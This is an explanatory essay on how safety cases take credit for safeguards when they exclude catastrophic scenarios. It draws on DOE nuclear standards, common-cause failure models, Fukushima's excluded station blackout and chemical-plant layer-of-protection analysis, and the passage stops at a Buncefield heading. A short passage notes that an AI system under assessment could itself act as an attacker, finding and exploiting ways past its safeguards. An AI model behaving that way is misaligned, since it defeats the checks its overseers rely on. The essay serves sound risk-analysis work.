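# When safety cases take credit for mitigations to exclude catastrophic scenarios

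## What it means to take credit for a mitigation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Nuclear operators and chemical companies have written such arguments for decades, sometimes under other names, and developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write them too. A safety case does not carry over to a different setting, such as when a waste store assessed for a remote site is built beside a town, or when an AI model assessed for use only through its developer's servers is released for anyone to download.

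The argument in a safety case is about scenarios, which are courses of events that could end in harm. For example, a forklift punctures a drum, the contents catch fire, and smoke carries radioactive dust over the site fence. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) breaks risk into four questions about scenarios: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period.

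Almost any system that needs a safety case also has mitigations, which are measures meant to prevent or limit a harm. A safeguard is a mitigation such as a lock, a sprinkler, or a classifier (an AI model that screens another model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones). Inherent risk is the risk before the assessor counts any mitigation, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Assessors take credit for a mitigation when they lower the risk estimate because they expect the mitigation to work.

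The US Department of Energy (DOE) has an unusually explicit procedure for taking credit for mitigations. Contractors who follow its 2014 standard for nuclear facilities other than reactors analyse serious accidents twice. In the first pass, the unmitigated analysis, they assume that the sprinklers and ventilation filters don't work and that no operator intervenes. In the second pass, they put the controls back and see how far the estimate falls. In a set of published answers about the standard, DOE (2026) gives the example of a filter that stops 99.9% of particles, for which the credit is a thousandfold reduction in the consequences of a release. However, DNFSB's *Implementation of Department of Energy Standard 3009-2014*, from the federal board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites, found no widespread use of the standard a decade after its publication.

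### Why count safeguards at all

The harm that people suffer depends on the risk that remains after mitigation. A cautious reader might still prefer to give no credit and judge every system by its inherent risk. But Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes the purpose of risk analysis as making the best use of limited resources by finding a system's weak points before an accident, and an estimate that ignores working safeguards is poorly suited to that purpose.

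Suppose a plant faces two threats that would do equal harm. One occurs every year, but the safeguard against it fails only 1 time in 10,000. The other occurs once a century and has no safeguard. The yearly threat has a hundred times the inherent risk of the rare one, but after accounting for the safeguard, the rare threat has a hundred times the residual risk. A manager who looks only at inherent risk will duplicate a safeguard that already works and leave the plant unprotected against the rare threat.

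A safeguard also lowers the estimated risk only if assessors give it credit. The National Academies compute a measure's effectiveness as the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. If assessors never gave credit, that difference would always be zero, and a company that let its filters clog would report the same risk as one that replaced them every month. So the real disputes are about how much credit a safeguard has earned and on what evidence.

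### The sum, and what can drop out of it

Residual risk is a sum over scenarios:

risk = Σ (threat frequency × conditional failure probability × harm)

Threat frequency is how often the threat arrives. Conditional failure probability is the chance that the safeguards fail once it has arrived, and harm is the damage if they do. Inherent risk is the same sum with the conditional failure probability set to 1 and the harm not reduced by any safeguard. A lock gets credit for lowering the conditional failure probability, while a filter that lets less material escape gets credit for reducing the harm. The total is an average loss per year, which Paté-Cornell considers an inadequate basis for decisions by anyone who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, so it is useful to look at the separate terms of the sum as well.

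Assessors most easily forget that a safeguard's failure probability must be conditional on the dangerous scenario. Imagine a fire pump that starts in 99 of 100 monthly tests. Its failure probability on an ordinary day is 1 in 100, but after an earthquake, with the power out and the water main broken, it might be 1 in 2. An assessor who wants to take credit for the pump against fires that follow earthquakes needs the second number, and the monthly tests provide almost no information about it. A safeguard has a threat-dependent failure if it is more likely to fail in the dangerous scenario than on an ordinary day.

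A safety case can make a scenario's contribution to the total risk small by discounting it, which means multiplying it by the safeguard's low probability of failure, or by excluding it from the total altogether. When the safeguard is good, the two totals are nearly equal, so people switch from one method to the other without noticing. But if the scenario is discounted, a critic can ask where the 1 in 100 came from and see how the total changes with 1 in 10 instead. The total also rises automatically if the threat becomes more frequent. An excluded scenario adds zero however much the threat grows or the safeguard decays. Japan's safety guide for nuclear plants excluded a long blackout in this way before the Fukushima accident of 2011.

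A safety case has to leave out some scenarios, because nobody can list them all. DOE lets contractors leave out an external accident, such as an aircraft crash, if a conservative calculation puts its likelihood below one in a million per year. It doesn't accept that cutoff for accidents that arise from a plant's own operations, such as a "red oil" explosion (a runaway reaction between solvent and nitric acid). A contractor may rule those out only by showing that they would take a long chain of unlikely human errors for which nobody has a motive, or that they are physically impossible. The argument that an accident is physically impossible may not depend on anything that the plant's safety features or procedures control. A safeguard can therefore lower an accident's estimated likelihood, but it can't justify leaving the accident out of the analysis.

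Paté-Cornell makes the weaker demand that anyone who decides to ignore a rare but grave event do so explicitly. The mining consultancy SRK goes further. In an article that also promotes a commercial tool, it calls it censorship to admit only "credible" scenarios at the start, and argues that assessors should drop scenarios as negligible only after analysing them. Most assessors don't have time for that, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude a scenario.

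### One example, three answers

Suppose a threat arrives once a decade on average and must get past two safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. That failure rate is conventional. DOE gives 0.01 as a sample failure probability for a preventive control, provided the contractor can justify it. How often a threat gets past both safeguards then depends entirely on how the two failures are related.

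| Assumption about the two safeguards | Chance that both fail when a threat arrives | Harmful events per year | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their failures are independent | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| A tenth of each one's failures share a cause | about 0.00108 | about 0.000108 | about 11 times higher |
| 1 attacker in 20 can defeat both | about 0.0501 | about 0.00501 | about 500 times higher |

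If the failures are independent, the assessor multiplies 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 to get 0.00001, or one harmful event in 100,000 years, which is rare enough that most people would stop worrying.

The middle row allows for common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several safeguards. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two pressure sensors that read through a single tap. If solids plug the tap, both sensors fail at once, and a technician who miscalibrates one may well miscalibrate the other. Engineers usually handle this with the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failure rate into an independent part and a part due to shared causes. Beta is the fraction due to shared causes. A beta of 10% is at the top of the 1% to 10% range that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, yields for sensors and for the devices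 that carry out the final safety action.

With that beta, each safeguard's 0.01 divides into 0.001 from shared causes and 0.009 from its own. The shared cause disables both safeguards with probability 0.001, and two separate failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, so the harm now occurs roughly once in 9,000 years. Over nine tenths of that total comes from the shared cause, so the money is better spent on separating the safeguards than on improving each one. Separation means using different designs, software, maintenance staff and locations, because Rausand tells engineers to look for similarities in these. The model is crude, since it assumes a failure hits either one component or all of them, and analysts often set beta by checklist or expert judgment. Even so, a rough beta is much better than assuming, without saying so, that beta is zero.

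In the last row, one attacker in 20 has the skill or money to defeat both safeguards, and the other 19 face them as before. The chance that both fail is then just over 0.05, nearly all of it from the capable attacker, and the harm comes about once in 200 years. If the company made each safeguard ten times more reliable against ordinary attackers, the rate would fall by less than one percent. Adding a third safeguard would do no better if the capable attacker could defeat that one too.

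Dependence between the safeguards cannot by itself explain the factor of 500 in the last row. If each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 across all threats, both fail together at most 1 time in 100, which is a hundred times the rate expected if they failed independently. The last row exceeds that limit because the 1% failure rate was measured on only nineteen of the twenty attackers and was wrong for the twentieth. Averaged over all twenty, each safeguard fails about 6% of the time.

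Failure figures from engineering mostly describe accidents. When DOE asks contractors to judge whether a chain of human errors is plausible, it tells them to consider a wide range of motives "short of intent to cause harm". That is reasonable for a rule about accidents, but a figure calibrated under it does not transfer to deliberate attackers. AI adds a further complication, because the attacker could be the system under assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system may itself find and exploit ways to fail that its designers never foresaw.

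### Circular credit

Credit for a mitigation is circular when the supporting evidence assumes that the excluded scenario is not happening. This can happen even when the assessor is sincere and each step looks sound by itself. Circular credit takes three forms.

**The standard omits the strongest attackers.** A company sets its security standard against ordinary criminals and leaves out the most capable groups, as one AI developer's standard does with some state-backed attackers. Auditors confirm that the company meets the standard, and its risk assessor cites the audit to say that theft is unlikely. But the audit supports that claim for only 19 in 20 attackers, and the assessor has applied it to all of them. In the worked example, this lowers the estimate from 0.005 a year to 0.00001, though no one has said anything false. The assessor can prevent this by writing the scope beside the number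 ("theft by attackers within the standard") and estimating the risk from the remaining attackers separately, however roughly.

**Evidence about the threat comes through the safeguard.** If an intrusion alarm has not rung for ten years, the site may be quiet or the alarm may have a cut wire. Take the same threat frequency of 0.1 a year and suppose that a working alarm catches 99 intruders in 100. A working alarm then has about a 37% chance of staying silent for a decade, while a dead one is certain to. Ten years of silence therefore raise the odds that the alarm is dead by a factor of about 2.7. The silence might instead mean that intruders are rarer than anyone thought, but the alarm's own record cannot separate the two explanations. Someone has to stage a break-in to check whether the alarm works. The crew made a related mistake before the 2010 oil-well disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, according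 to Paté-Cornell's account. After several near misses, they took hope from the fact that the well and its blowout preventer had not yet failed catastrophically.

If a team lists the threats to a plant by asking what each safeguard is for, every threat on the list will have a safeguard. The finding that "all identified threats are covered" then follows from the method and would be the same at a badly defended plant. DOE's standard rules out one version of this mistake by forbidding contractors to assume from the outset that limits on combustible material are in place. Those limits make a building-wide fire less likely, so a contractor who assumed them might conclude that such a fire is not plausible and never ask whether the building needs better sprinklers. DOE's later guidance explains that the assumption could skew the unmitigated analysis because a limit on combustibles, unlike concrete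 walls, is not inherent to the building.

The same guidance has a useful rule for exclusions that look physical. Contractors may leave out radioactive material in very strong shipping containers when they work out a facility's hazard category, but DOE does not let them carry that exclusion over into the accident analysis. There, they can exclude the material from a given accident only if they show that the containers would hold under the conditions of that accident, which means giving evidence about the conditional failure probability.

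Wisakanto and colleagues propose starting the search for an AI system's hazards with what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, rather than with a selection of commonly cited dangers. This keeps safeguards out of the starting point but doesn't address the team's own blind spots. They also note that current assessments often leave their assumptions about mitigations undocumented, and that the whole assessment may be invalid if those assumptions fail. Readers also can't check undocumented assumptions for circularity.

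### How low an estimate can credibly go

An assessor who avoids all of these traps may still have made a mistake that nobody has found. This possibility hardly matters for ordinary risks, but it can matter more than everything in the calculation when the risk is very small, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows with a short probability argument.

When a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is its probability on the condition that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

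P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which here is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw, which the report leaves out, then adds one in a million. This makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the omitted term. More careful arithmetic inside the argument would not help, because even if the report's figure were one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

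Ord and colleagues cite a study that helps to judge whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a serious flaw. It estimated that journals would retract between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. This rate is a loose proxy, because physics may be less error-prone than medicine, while many flawed papers are never retracted. A safety case also usually comes from an organisation that wants a particular answer, and Ord and colleagues list that sort of expectation among the causes of bad models.

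Their best example comes from particle physics. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, an influential analysis put the risk that it would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. Part of the reasoning was that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for ages, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. Observers would find their planet intact however dangerous such collisions were, because destroyed planets have no observers. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year. The argument was flawed but its conclusion held, which is evidence about both parts of the second term.

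*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so a figure like this is best read as zero, assuming the argument behind it is correct.

An undiscovered flaw could also make the true risk lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall only slightly and could rise a great deal. A more serious objection is that the second term is itself hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that P(X|not A) is the hardest quantity in the formula to estimate, and they think people have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. A sceptic can argue that the formula therefore proves nothing, since choosing a large value for this unknown makes every experiment look reckless and choosing a tiny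 one makes the problem disappear.

The sceptic is right that the formula does not supply a number, but it does show that there is a choice between estimating the second term roughly and in effect setting it at zero, a value nobody would defend. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to them when a decision is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

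Safety cases are also better placed here than collider physics, because the inherent risk limits how high the risk can be if the argument is wrong. In the worked example, threats arrive 0.1 times a year, so harm would occur at most 0.1 times a year even if the whole argument for the two safeguards were wrong. If that argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing completely, the second term adds 0.0001 a year, ten times the headline figure of 0.00001. To keep the second term below the headline figure, the assessor would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the argument does not fail completely. This is a worst case, since most flaws would leave the safeguards partly working, and it assumes that the threat frequency is right. Readers can still use it to check a very low risk estimate, but only if the assessor has first worked out the inherent risk.

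A second argument can lower the limit. The 2008 safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers of argument. The first was that any black holes should decay at once. The second was that if they did not decay, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have been a danger. The third was that even if the second argument failed, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each layer covers some of the cases in which the previous one might be wrong. As with safeguards, the gain depends on the layers being independent. If two arguments for an AI safeguard rest on the same red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to defeat the safeguard), both will fail if the red team was too weak.

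## Fukushima and the blackout that Japan's safety guide left out

In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), which reviewed reactor safety for the government, endorsed a design guide that exempted plant designers from considering a long loss of all alternating-current (AC) power. The commission reasoned that someone would repair the power lines or the backup generators. In March 2011 three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down after they lost AC power and nobody could restore it in time.

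### Why a reactor needs power after it shuts down

Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. This decay heat starts at about 6% of full power and falls to around half a percent after a day. Fukushima's Unit 1 produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, so a day after shutdown its fuel would still have been producing about 7 megawatts, enough to boil off about ten tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel dries out, overheats and melts.

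The large pumps that replace the water and carry heat to the sea run on AC power, which normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, diesel generators start automatically. Each reactor at Fukushima had at least two, so that if one failed another could still supply power. The last backup is batteries, which supply direct current (DC) that can run instruments and valves but not the large pumps.

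Engineers call the loss of both the grid and the generators a station blackout. The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the cooling systems that can still work during a blackout, such as the isolation condenser, which turns the reactor's steam back into water by natural circulation once its valves are open. Operators need DC power to control these systems and to see whether they are running, so the batteries limit how long a plant can safely wait for AC power to return. Fukushima's batteries were designed to last at least eight hours.

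### The grounds for the exclusion

A month after the accident, The Japan Times' *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011) quoted the guide's reasoning that the repair of transmission lines or emergency AC systems "can be expected in such cases". A fuller but unofficial translation, posted by tsutsuji in the online forum thread *Fukushima Management and Government Performance*, adds that designers did not have to assume a total loss of AC power if the emergency generators were reliable enough, for instance because operators kept them running.

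The commission took credit for repair and excluded the blackout scenario on that basis. It gave no repair time and did not specify what might have caused the blackout. Crews usually repair a power line quickly after a lightning strike, but that record is weak evidence of how fast they would work after an earthquake that had also blocked the roads. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 study by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes similar reasoning behind the lack of detailed blackout analysis for the plant. Analysts assumed that the grid would soon recover and that a reactor without power could draw it from a neighbouring reactor, which works only if that reactor still has power.

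After the accident, an NSC spokesman told The Japan Times that the guides were not binding. Kenzo Miya, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, disagreed, because utilities had to follow them to get permission for a new plant. The IAEA also found that people treated the guides as requirements in practice.

The NSC could have corrected the exclusion in the early 1990s, when a working group discussed revising the guide. Drawing on the Japanese parliament's investigation, the IAEA recounts that the commission involved the utilities heavily in this work. The group acknowledged in its report that a blackout of many hours might damage a reactor core, but it stressed the reliability of Japan's grid and emergency generators and concluded that the plants had sufficient defences. The guide stayed unchanged until the accident. According to The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting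 nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012), the group's report included a text written by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Fukushima's owner, which would have had to pay for any extra protection the guide required.

A reliable grid and reliable generators make blackouts rarer, but the working group needed to know how likely repair was once both had failed.

### What happened on 11 March 2011

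The earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running, and their control rods stopped the chain reaction as designed. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for inspection.

Seven power lines served the site, one of them out of use for maintenance. The earthquake cut off the rest by damaging circuit breakers, causing electrical arcs at pylons and toppling a pylon that carried both lines to Units 5 and 6. Six of the seven lines ran to the same substation, and up to four shared pylons. The IAEA concluded that the supply formally met its standard for multiple lines, but that the lines had little independence from one another.

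Twelve of the thirteen diesel generators were available, and all twelve started. For about fifty minutes the plant was in a condition its designers had prepared for. The tsunami then peaked at 15:37. A cross-section in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) shows the flood level at 14 metres above the sea. The ground beside the reactors was at 10 metres.

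| Equipment | After the earthquake | After the tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| Grid lines | None supplying power | None supplying power |
| Twelve available diesel generators | All running | One still supplying power |
| Main switchgear, Units 1 to 5 | Working | Unusable |
| Batteries, Units 1, 2 and 4 | Working | Flooded |
| Batteries, Unit 3 | Working | Worked until they ran down |

Most of the generators were in basements and relied on seawater for cooling. Two air-cooled generators, which served Units 2 and 4, stayed dry on the ground floor of another building. They were useless because the switchboards connecting them to the reactors were in that building's basement, which flooded.

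Only generator 6B, at Unit 6, kept working. It stood on the ground floor of its own building, it was air-cooled and so didn't need the flooded seawater pumps, and some of Unit 6's switchgear stayed dry. Staff later shared its power with Unit 5, and neither reactor melted down. This was partly luck. Generator 6B was one of three air-cooled generators that TEPCO added in the 1990s, and TEPCO chose air cooling because the seawater system had no spare capacity.

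The damage to the switchgear undermined the guide's argument most directly. The IAEA notes that the main electrical distribution in Units 1 to 5 could not have delivered power even if the grid or the generators had been restored, so a repaired transmission line would have had almost nothing to connect to. Debris covered the site, manhole covers were missing, and aftershocks and further tsunami interrupted the work. The wave that disabled the generators also prevented the repairs that were supposed to make a long blackout impossible.

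In Unit 1, the loss of DC power triggered a safety circuit that closed the isolation condenser's valves. Staff at the emergency centre believed the condenser was still cooling the reactor and had no instrument readings to show otherwise. TEPCO's later analysis, which the National Diet of Japan reproduces, puts the start of core damage at about 18:50, little more than three hours after the tsunami. Damage began at Unit 3 on the morning of 13 March and at Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March, about three days after the tsunami but still before power was restored.

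The earthquake cut off the grid, which left the plant dependent on its generators, and also caused the tsunami that flooded them. Routine start-up tests could not have revealed how likely this threat-dependent failure was. A beta factor of a few percent would not have reflected that likelihood either, because the flood disabled nearly every generator at once.

### The US rule and the method behind it

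The IAEA writes that engineers once regarded severe reactor accidents as hypothetical. That changed with probabilistic work such as the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen carried out for US regulators.

The study combined event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as the loss of the grid, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safeguard and traces it back to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. The analyst calculates the frequency of an accident by multiplying the frequency of the mishap by the probability of each branch on the path to the accident, given what has already gone wrong.

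For example, suppose a plant loses the grid once in ten years, both its generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and 1 time in 10 nobody restores power before the batteries run down. Multiplying these gives core damage once in 100,000 years. A flood that comes once in 10,000 years and disables the grid connection, generators and batteries together would cause core damage without any further failures, so it contributes ten times as much risk as the grid failure sequence. An analyst who leaves out the flood will report less than a tenth of the total risk.

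In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but thought it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities. The group could not tell whether those probabilities were too high or too low, and it was not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study concluded. Japan's assessments had a similar weakness decades later.

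Probabilistic studies in the 1970s also drew attention to blackouts, and experience at US plants raised concern. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item A-44* refers to numerous reports of diesel generators that failed to start and run. The industry opposed a rule on blackouts. According to *Disaster by Design*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, companies argued that a plant was extremely unlikely to lose the grid and its own power supplies at the same time.

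The NRC adopted the rule anyway in 1988. The eCFR's *Loss of all alternating current power* requires every plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified duration and recover from it. The duration depends on how reliable the plant's generators are, how often it is likely to lose grid power, and how long that power would probably take to return. US regulators therefore also gave credit for repair, but they specified how long it could take and required each plant to survive until then.

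The Union of Concerned Scientists cites an event that soon provided a counterexample to the industry's argument. In March 1990 a truck at the Vogtle plant in Georgia knocked out the line that supplied Unit 1's safety equipment while one of the unit's two generators was under maintenance. The other generator started and then stopped, leaving the safety equipment without AC power for 36 minutes. The reactor was already shut down, and no disaster followed.

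The US rule also had large gaps. Plants typically had to cope with a blackout for only four to eight hours, and the IAEA notes that regulators had generally not considered also losing DC power. The NRC says the rule assumed a blackout at only one reactor on a site. Fukushima exceeded all of these assumptions, and a year later the NRC began considering amendments with its notice *Station Blackout* (2012). A plant that met the US rule could still have melted down in the same flood. But the rule kept blackouts in the safety case and set a duration that critics could challenge and regulators could lengthen.

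### An estimate of one meltdown in 26 million years

Japanese utilities also used the probabilistic method, but mostly for failures that began inside the plant, such as a broken pump or an operator's mistake. They generally left out earthquakes, tsunami, fires and internal floods. On this basis the NSC declared in 1992 that severe accidents were so unlikely that they "could not occur from an engineering viewpoint", and it left the utilities to prepare for them.

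The reported frequency of core damage at Unit 1 was 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or once in about 26 million years. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the final report by the government's Investigation Committee, TEPCO put the chance of a tsunami above the design height much higher, at around 1 in 10,000 a year, and concluded that the risk was not high.

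That conclusion was not absurd, since 1 in 10,000 a year is also the IAEA's target for core damage at existing plants, but it could not be reconciled with the other figure. If every such wave led to core damage, tsunamis alone would cause it about 2,600 times as often as the reported estimate. Even if only one wave in a hundred did, tsunamis would still contribute 26 times as much as everything included in the estimate.

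TEPCO said it had not assessed the tsunami risk because the uncertainties were large and no established method existed. The IAEA rejects this explanation because reporting uncertainty is a normal part of such an assessment. TEPCO in effect treated the risk as zero by leaving tsunamis out.

Shunsuke Kondo, who had chaired the NSC's working group on probabilistic assessment, told the Investigation Committee that the group had expected results for internal failures to apply to earthquakes too, "as long as plant state does not go over the cliff-edge". This is circular credit, because the results would cover an earthquake only if it was too mild to cause the accident in question.

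### Was the tsunami estimate the real mistake?

A defender of the guide could argue that the exclusion was harmless and that the mistake was underestimating the tsunami's height. The generators survived the earthquake, and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) later attributed the loss of one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems to the tsunami. At the Tokai Daini plant further south, the owner had raised its design tsunami height in 2007 and built a 7-metre wall around the seawater pumps, which held against a 5.4-metre wave. If TEPCO had kept the water out at Fukushima, the guide's assumption about repairs might never have been tested.

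The tsunami's height was also hard to estimate. Seismologists told the Investigation Committee that they had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along that coast. But TEPCO had warnings. One of its trial calculations put the flood height at 15.7 metres, above the 6.1-metre design height it set in 2009. The company doubted the calculation's assumptions, referred the matter to Japan's civil engineering society and left the plant unchanged while it waited.

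The tsunami estimate was a serious error, but it does not excuse leaving the blackout out of the guide. In 1991, a year after the NSC endorsed the guide, a corroded pipe in Unit 1's turbine building leaked seawater into a generator room. The IAEA argues that after such an incident, analysts could not have put the frequency of flooding in the generator, battery and switchgear rooms below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, each reactor would have about a 4% chance of such flooding over forty years, even without a tsunami.

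Preparing for a blackout is also useful because no one has to predict the cause. A spare generator on high ground, with a dry place to connect it, helps after a tsunami, a burst pipe or a fire. TEPCO benefited in this way in 2011, when crews pumped water into the reactors through connections that the company had added after an earthquake at another of its plants.

The exclusion probably also made the tsunami warnings easier to ignore. The National Diet of Japan found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. Because the guide did not require anyone to plan for a long blackout, this known weakness did not put the plant in breach of it.

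It is uncertain whether a better guide would have prevented the meltdowns. A rule copied from the United States might have led the plant to install eight-hour batteries in the same basements that flooded. Toshio Fujishiro, a reactor safety expert who had advised the NSC, told the Investigation Committee that both the assumed tsunami and the assumed length of a power loss had been "lenient". His view fits the evidence best. The plant flooded because the tsunami estimate was too low, and it had no prepared way to cope once the power was gone because the guide had excluded long blackouts.

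### What practical elimination demands

Nuclear designers still have to set some scenarios aside, and the IAEA has a strict test for the worst ones. Its 2012 design standard introduced the practical elimination of accident sequences that could lead to an early or a large release of radioactive material. A draft IAEA guide (2022) defines an early release as one that would require measures such as evacuation but would probably not leave enough time for them to work fully. It defines a large release as one where measures limited in time and area could not protect people and the environment.

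A designer can claim practical elimination by showing that an accident sequence is physically impossible or by showing, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. Unlike DOE's test of physical impossibility, the second route lets safety features count, but IAEA guidance doesn't accept a calculated frequency below some cutoff as sufficient proof. The designer also has to explain which features prevent the release and why they would work in the conditions of that accident. Natural hazards are especially difficult because records are often too short to establish that a sufficiently destructive event happens less than once in a million years.

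The NSC's argument would have failed this test. A long blackout was plainly possible, and the NSC called it extremely unlikely because Japanese power supplies worked well in ordinary conditions. Nobody had shown that crews could restore power to a flooded plant after a major earthquake.

The test concerns releases, however, so a designer only has to show that a long blackout would not lead to a large or early release, not that one will never happen. The plant might, for instance, have cooling equipment on high ground with its own power supply and separate switchgear. The IAEA also included provision for portable power and cooling equipment in the same design standard. To claim credit for this portable equipment, an operator would need evidence that staff can get it working in the dark, with the roads blocked and several reactors in trouble at once.

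## Chemical plants and the rules for which safeguards may be counted

Chemical engineers have general rules for when a safeguard may lower a risk estimate. The rules are part of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified calculation that companies developed in the 1990s. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety published the first book on the method in 2001.

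The analyst considers one accident at a time, such as a petrol tank overflowing, and begins with the initiating event, the failure or error that starts it. The analyst then multiplies the event's frequency by the failure probability of each safeguard that qualifies, as along one path of an event tree, using figures rounded to the nearest power of ten. If the resulting accident frequency is above the company's target, the plant needs another safeguard.

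Analysts first have to find the initiating events. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which British companies, regulators and trade unions wrote together, tells them to leave every safeguard off the diagram at this stage, partly so that they notice causes no safeguard covers.

### Three tests and a cap

AIChE lists seven attributes of a safeguard that counts, including protection against tampering. The Process Safety Leadership Group uses three tests.

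A safeguard must be effective against the specific accident being considered, which means that it detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time. A high-level alarm doesn't meet this requirement by itself, because someone still has to hear it and close a valve. A safeguard that is effective against one accident may also be ineffective against another. The wall around a tank may keep spilled petrol out of the groundwater, but it can't stop the petrol from forming an explosive cloud.

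A safeguard must also be independent of the initiating event and of the other safeguards. If a stuck gauge causes the overflow, the analyst can't take credit for an alarm that relies on that gauge. In the simplest version of the method, if an operator's mistake starts the accident, the analyst also can't assume that the same operator will respond correctly to the alarm.

Finally, a safeguard must be auditable. The company has to know how the safeguard's performance could degrade, what to check and how often, and whether staff are doing the checks rigorously. For safeguards that depend on people, this includes watching those people carry out drills.

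A safeguard that passes the tests still receives only limited credit. IEC (2003), the first edition of the international standard IEC 61511, sets four safety integrity levels for automatic safety systems in process plants. It also caps the credit for the ordinary control system, which runs the plant from day to day. The British guidance applies the same cap to alarms that come through that system and to automatic shut-offs that do not meet the standard.

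| Safeguard | Failure probability when needed | Most it can reduce the estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system, or an operator responding to its alarm | 0.1 at best | 10 times |
| Automatic shut-off that does not meet IEC 61511 | 0.1 at best | 10 times |
| Safety system at level 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 times |
| Safety system at level 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1,000 times |
| Safety system at level 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10,000 times |

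Level 4 allows ten times more credit than level 3, but IEC tells companies to avoid needing it where they can, because it is hard to achieve and maintain.

When the failure of a control system is the initiating event, the analyst may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years, even if the site's own data show a lower rate. The Process Safety Leadership Group explains that companies may make small changes to ordinary control systems without the rigorous review that the standard requires for safety systems. A good record may therefore describe the system as it was before such changes.

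The current edition of IEC 61511 also limits an ordinary control system to two roles in one accident sequence. It can be the cause and one safeguard, or two safeguards if something else is the cause. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee that develops the standard, says the committee thought a limit of one role would be too restrictive. By Marszal's calculations, two safeguards that share only a central processor can still cut the risk a hundredfold, but adding a third would not cut it a thousandfold.

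### A tank with a gauge and a switch

Suppose operators fill a petrol tank from a pipeline and use a level gauge to decide when to stop. The gauge sticks during filling once in ten years on average. A separate switch near the top of the tank should then close the valve automatically. The switch fails 1 time in 100, the lowest failure rate that may be claimed for a level 1 system. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

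Now suppose that one contractor maintains both devices and does poor work in 1 year out of 20. In a poor year the gauge sticks once and the switch fails 1 time in 10. In the other years both devices fail less often than average.

| | Poor years (1 in 20) | Other years (19 in 20) | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the gauge sticks per year | 1 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the switch fails when needed | 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0.01 |
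| Overflows per year | 0.1 | 0.00028 | 0.0053 |

The tank now overflows about once in 190 years, more than five times as often as before. The long-run averages for the two devices have not changed, so an analyst looking at each one separately would find nothing wrong. But half of the gauge's failures now come in poor years, when the switch is also most likely to fail. The chance that the switch fails once the gauge has stuck is therefore about 1 in 19 instead of 1 in 100. This is a common-cause failure even if the two devices share no parts.

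A cautious cap on credit can offset some of this error. An analyst who gave the switch only tenfold credit would estimate one overflow a century, which is more pessimistic than the true figure in the example. The cap would not be enough if the contractor always left the switch not working.

### The Buncefield explosion

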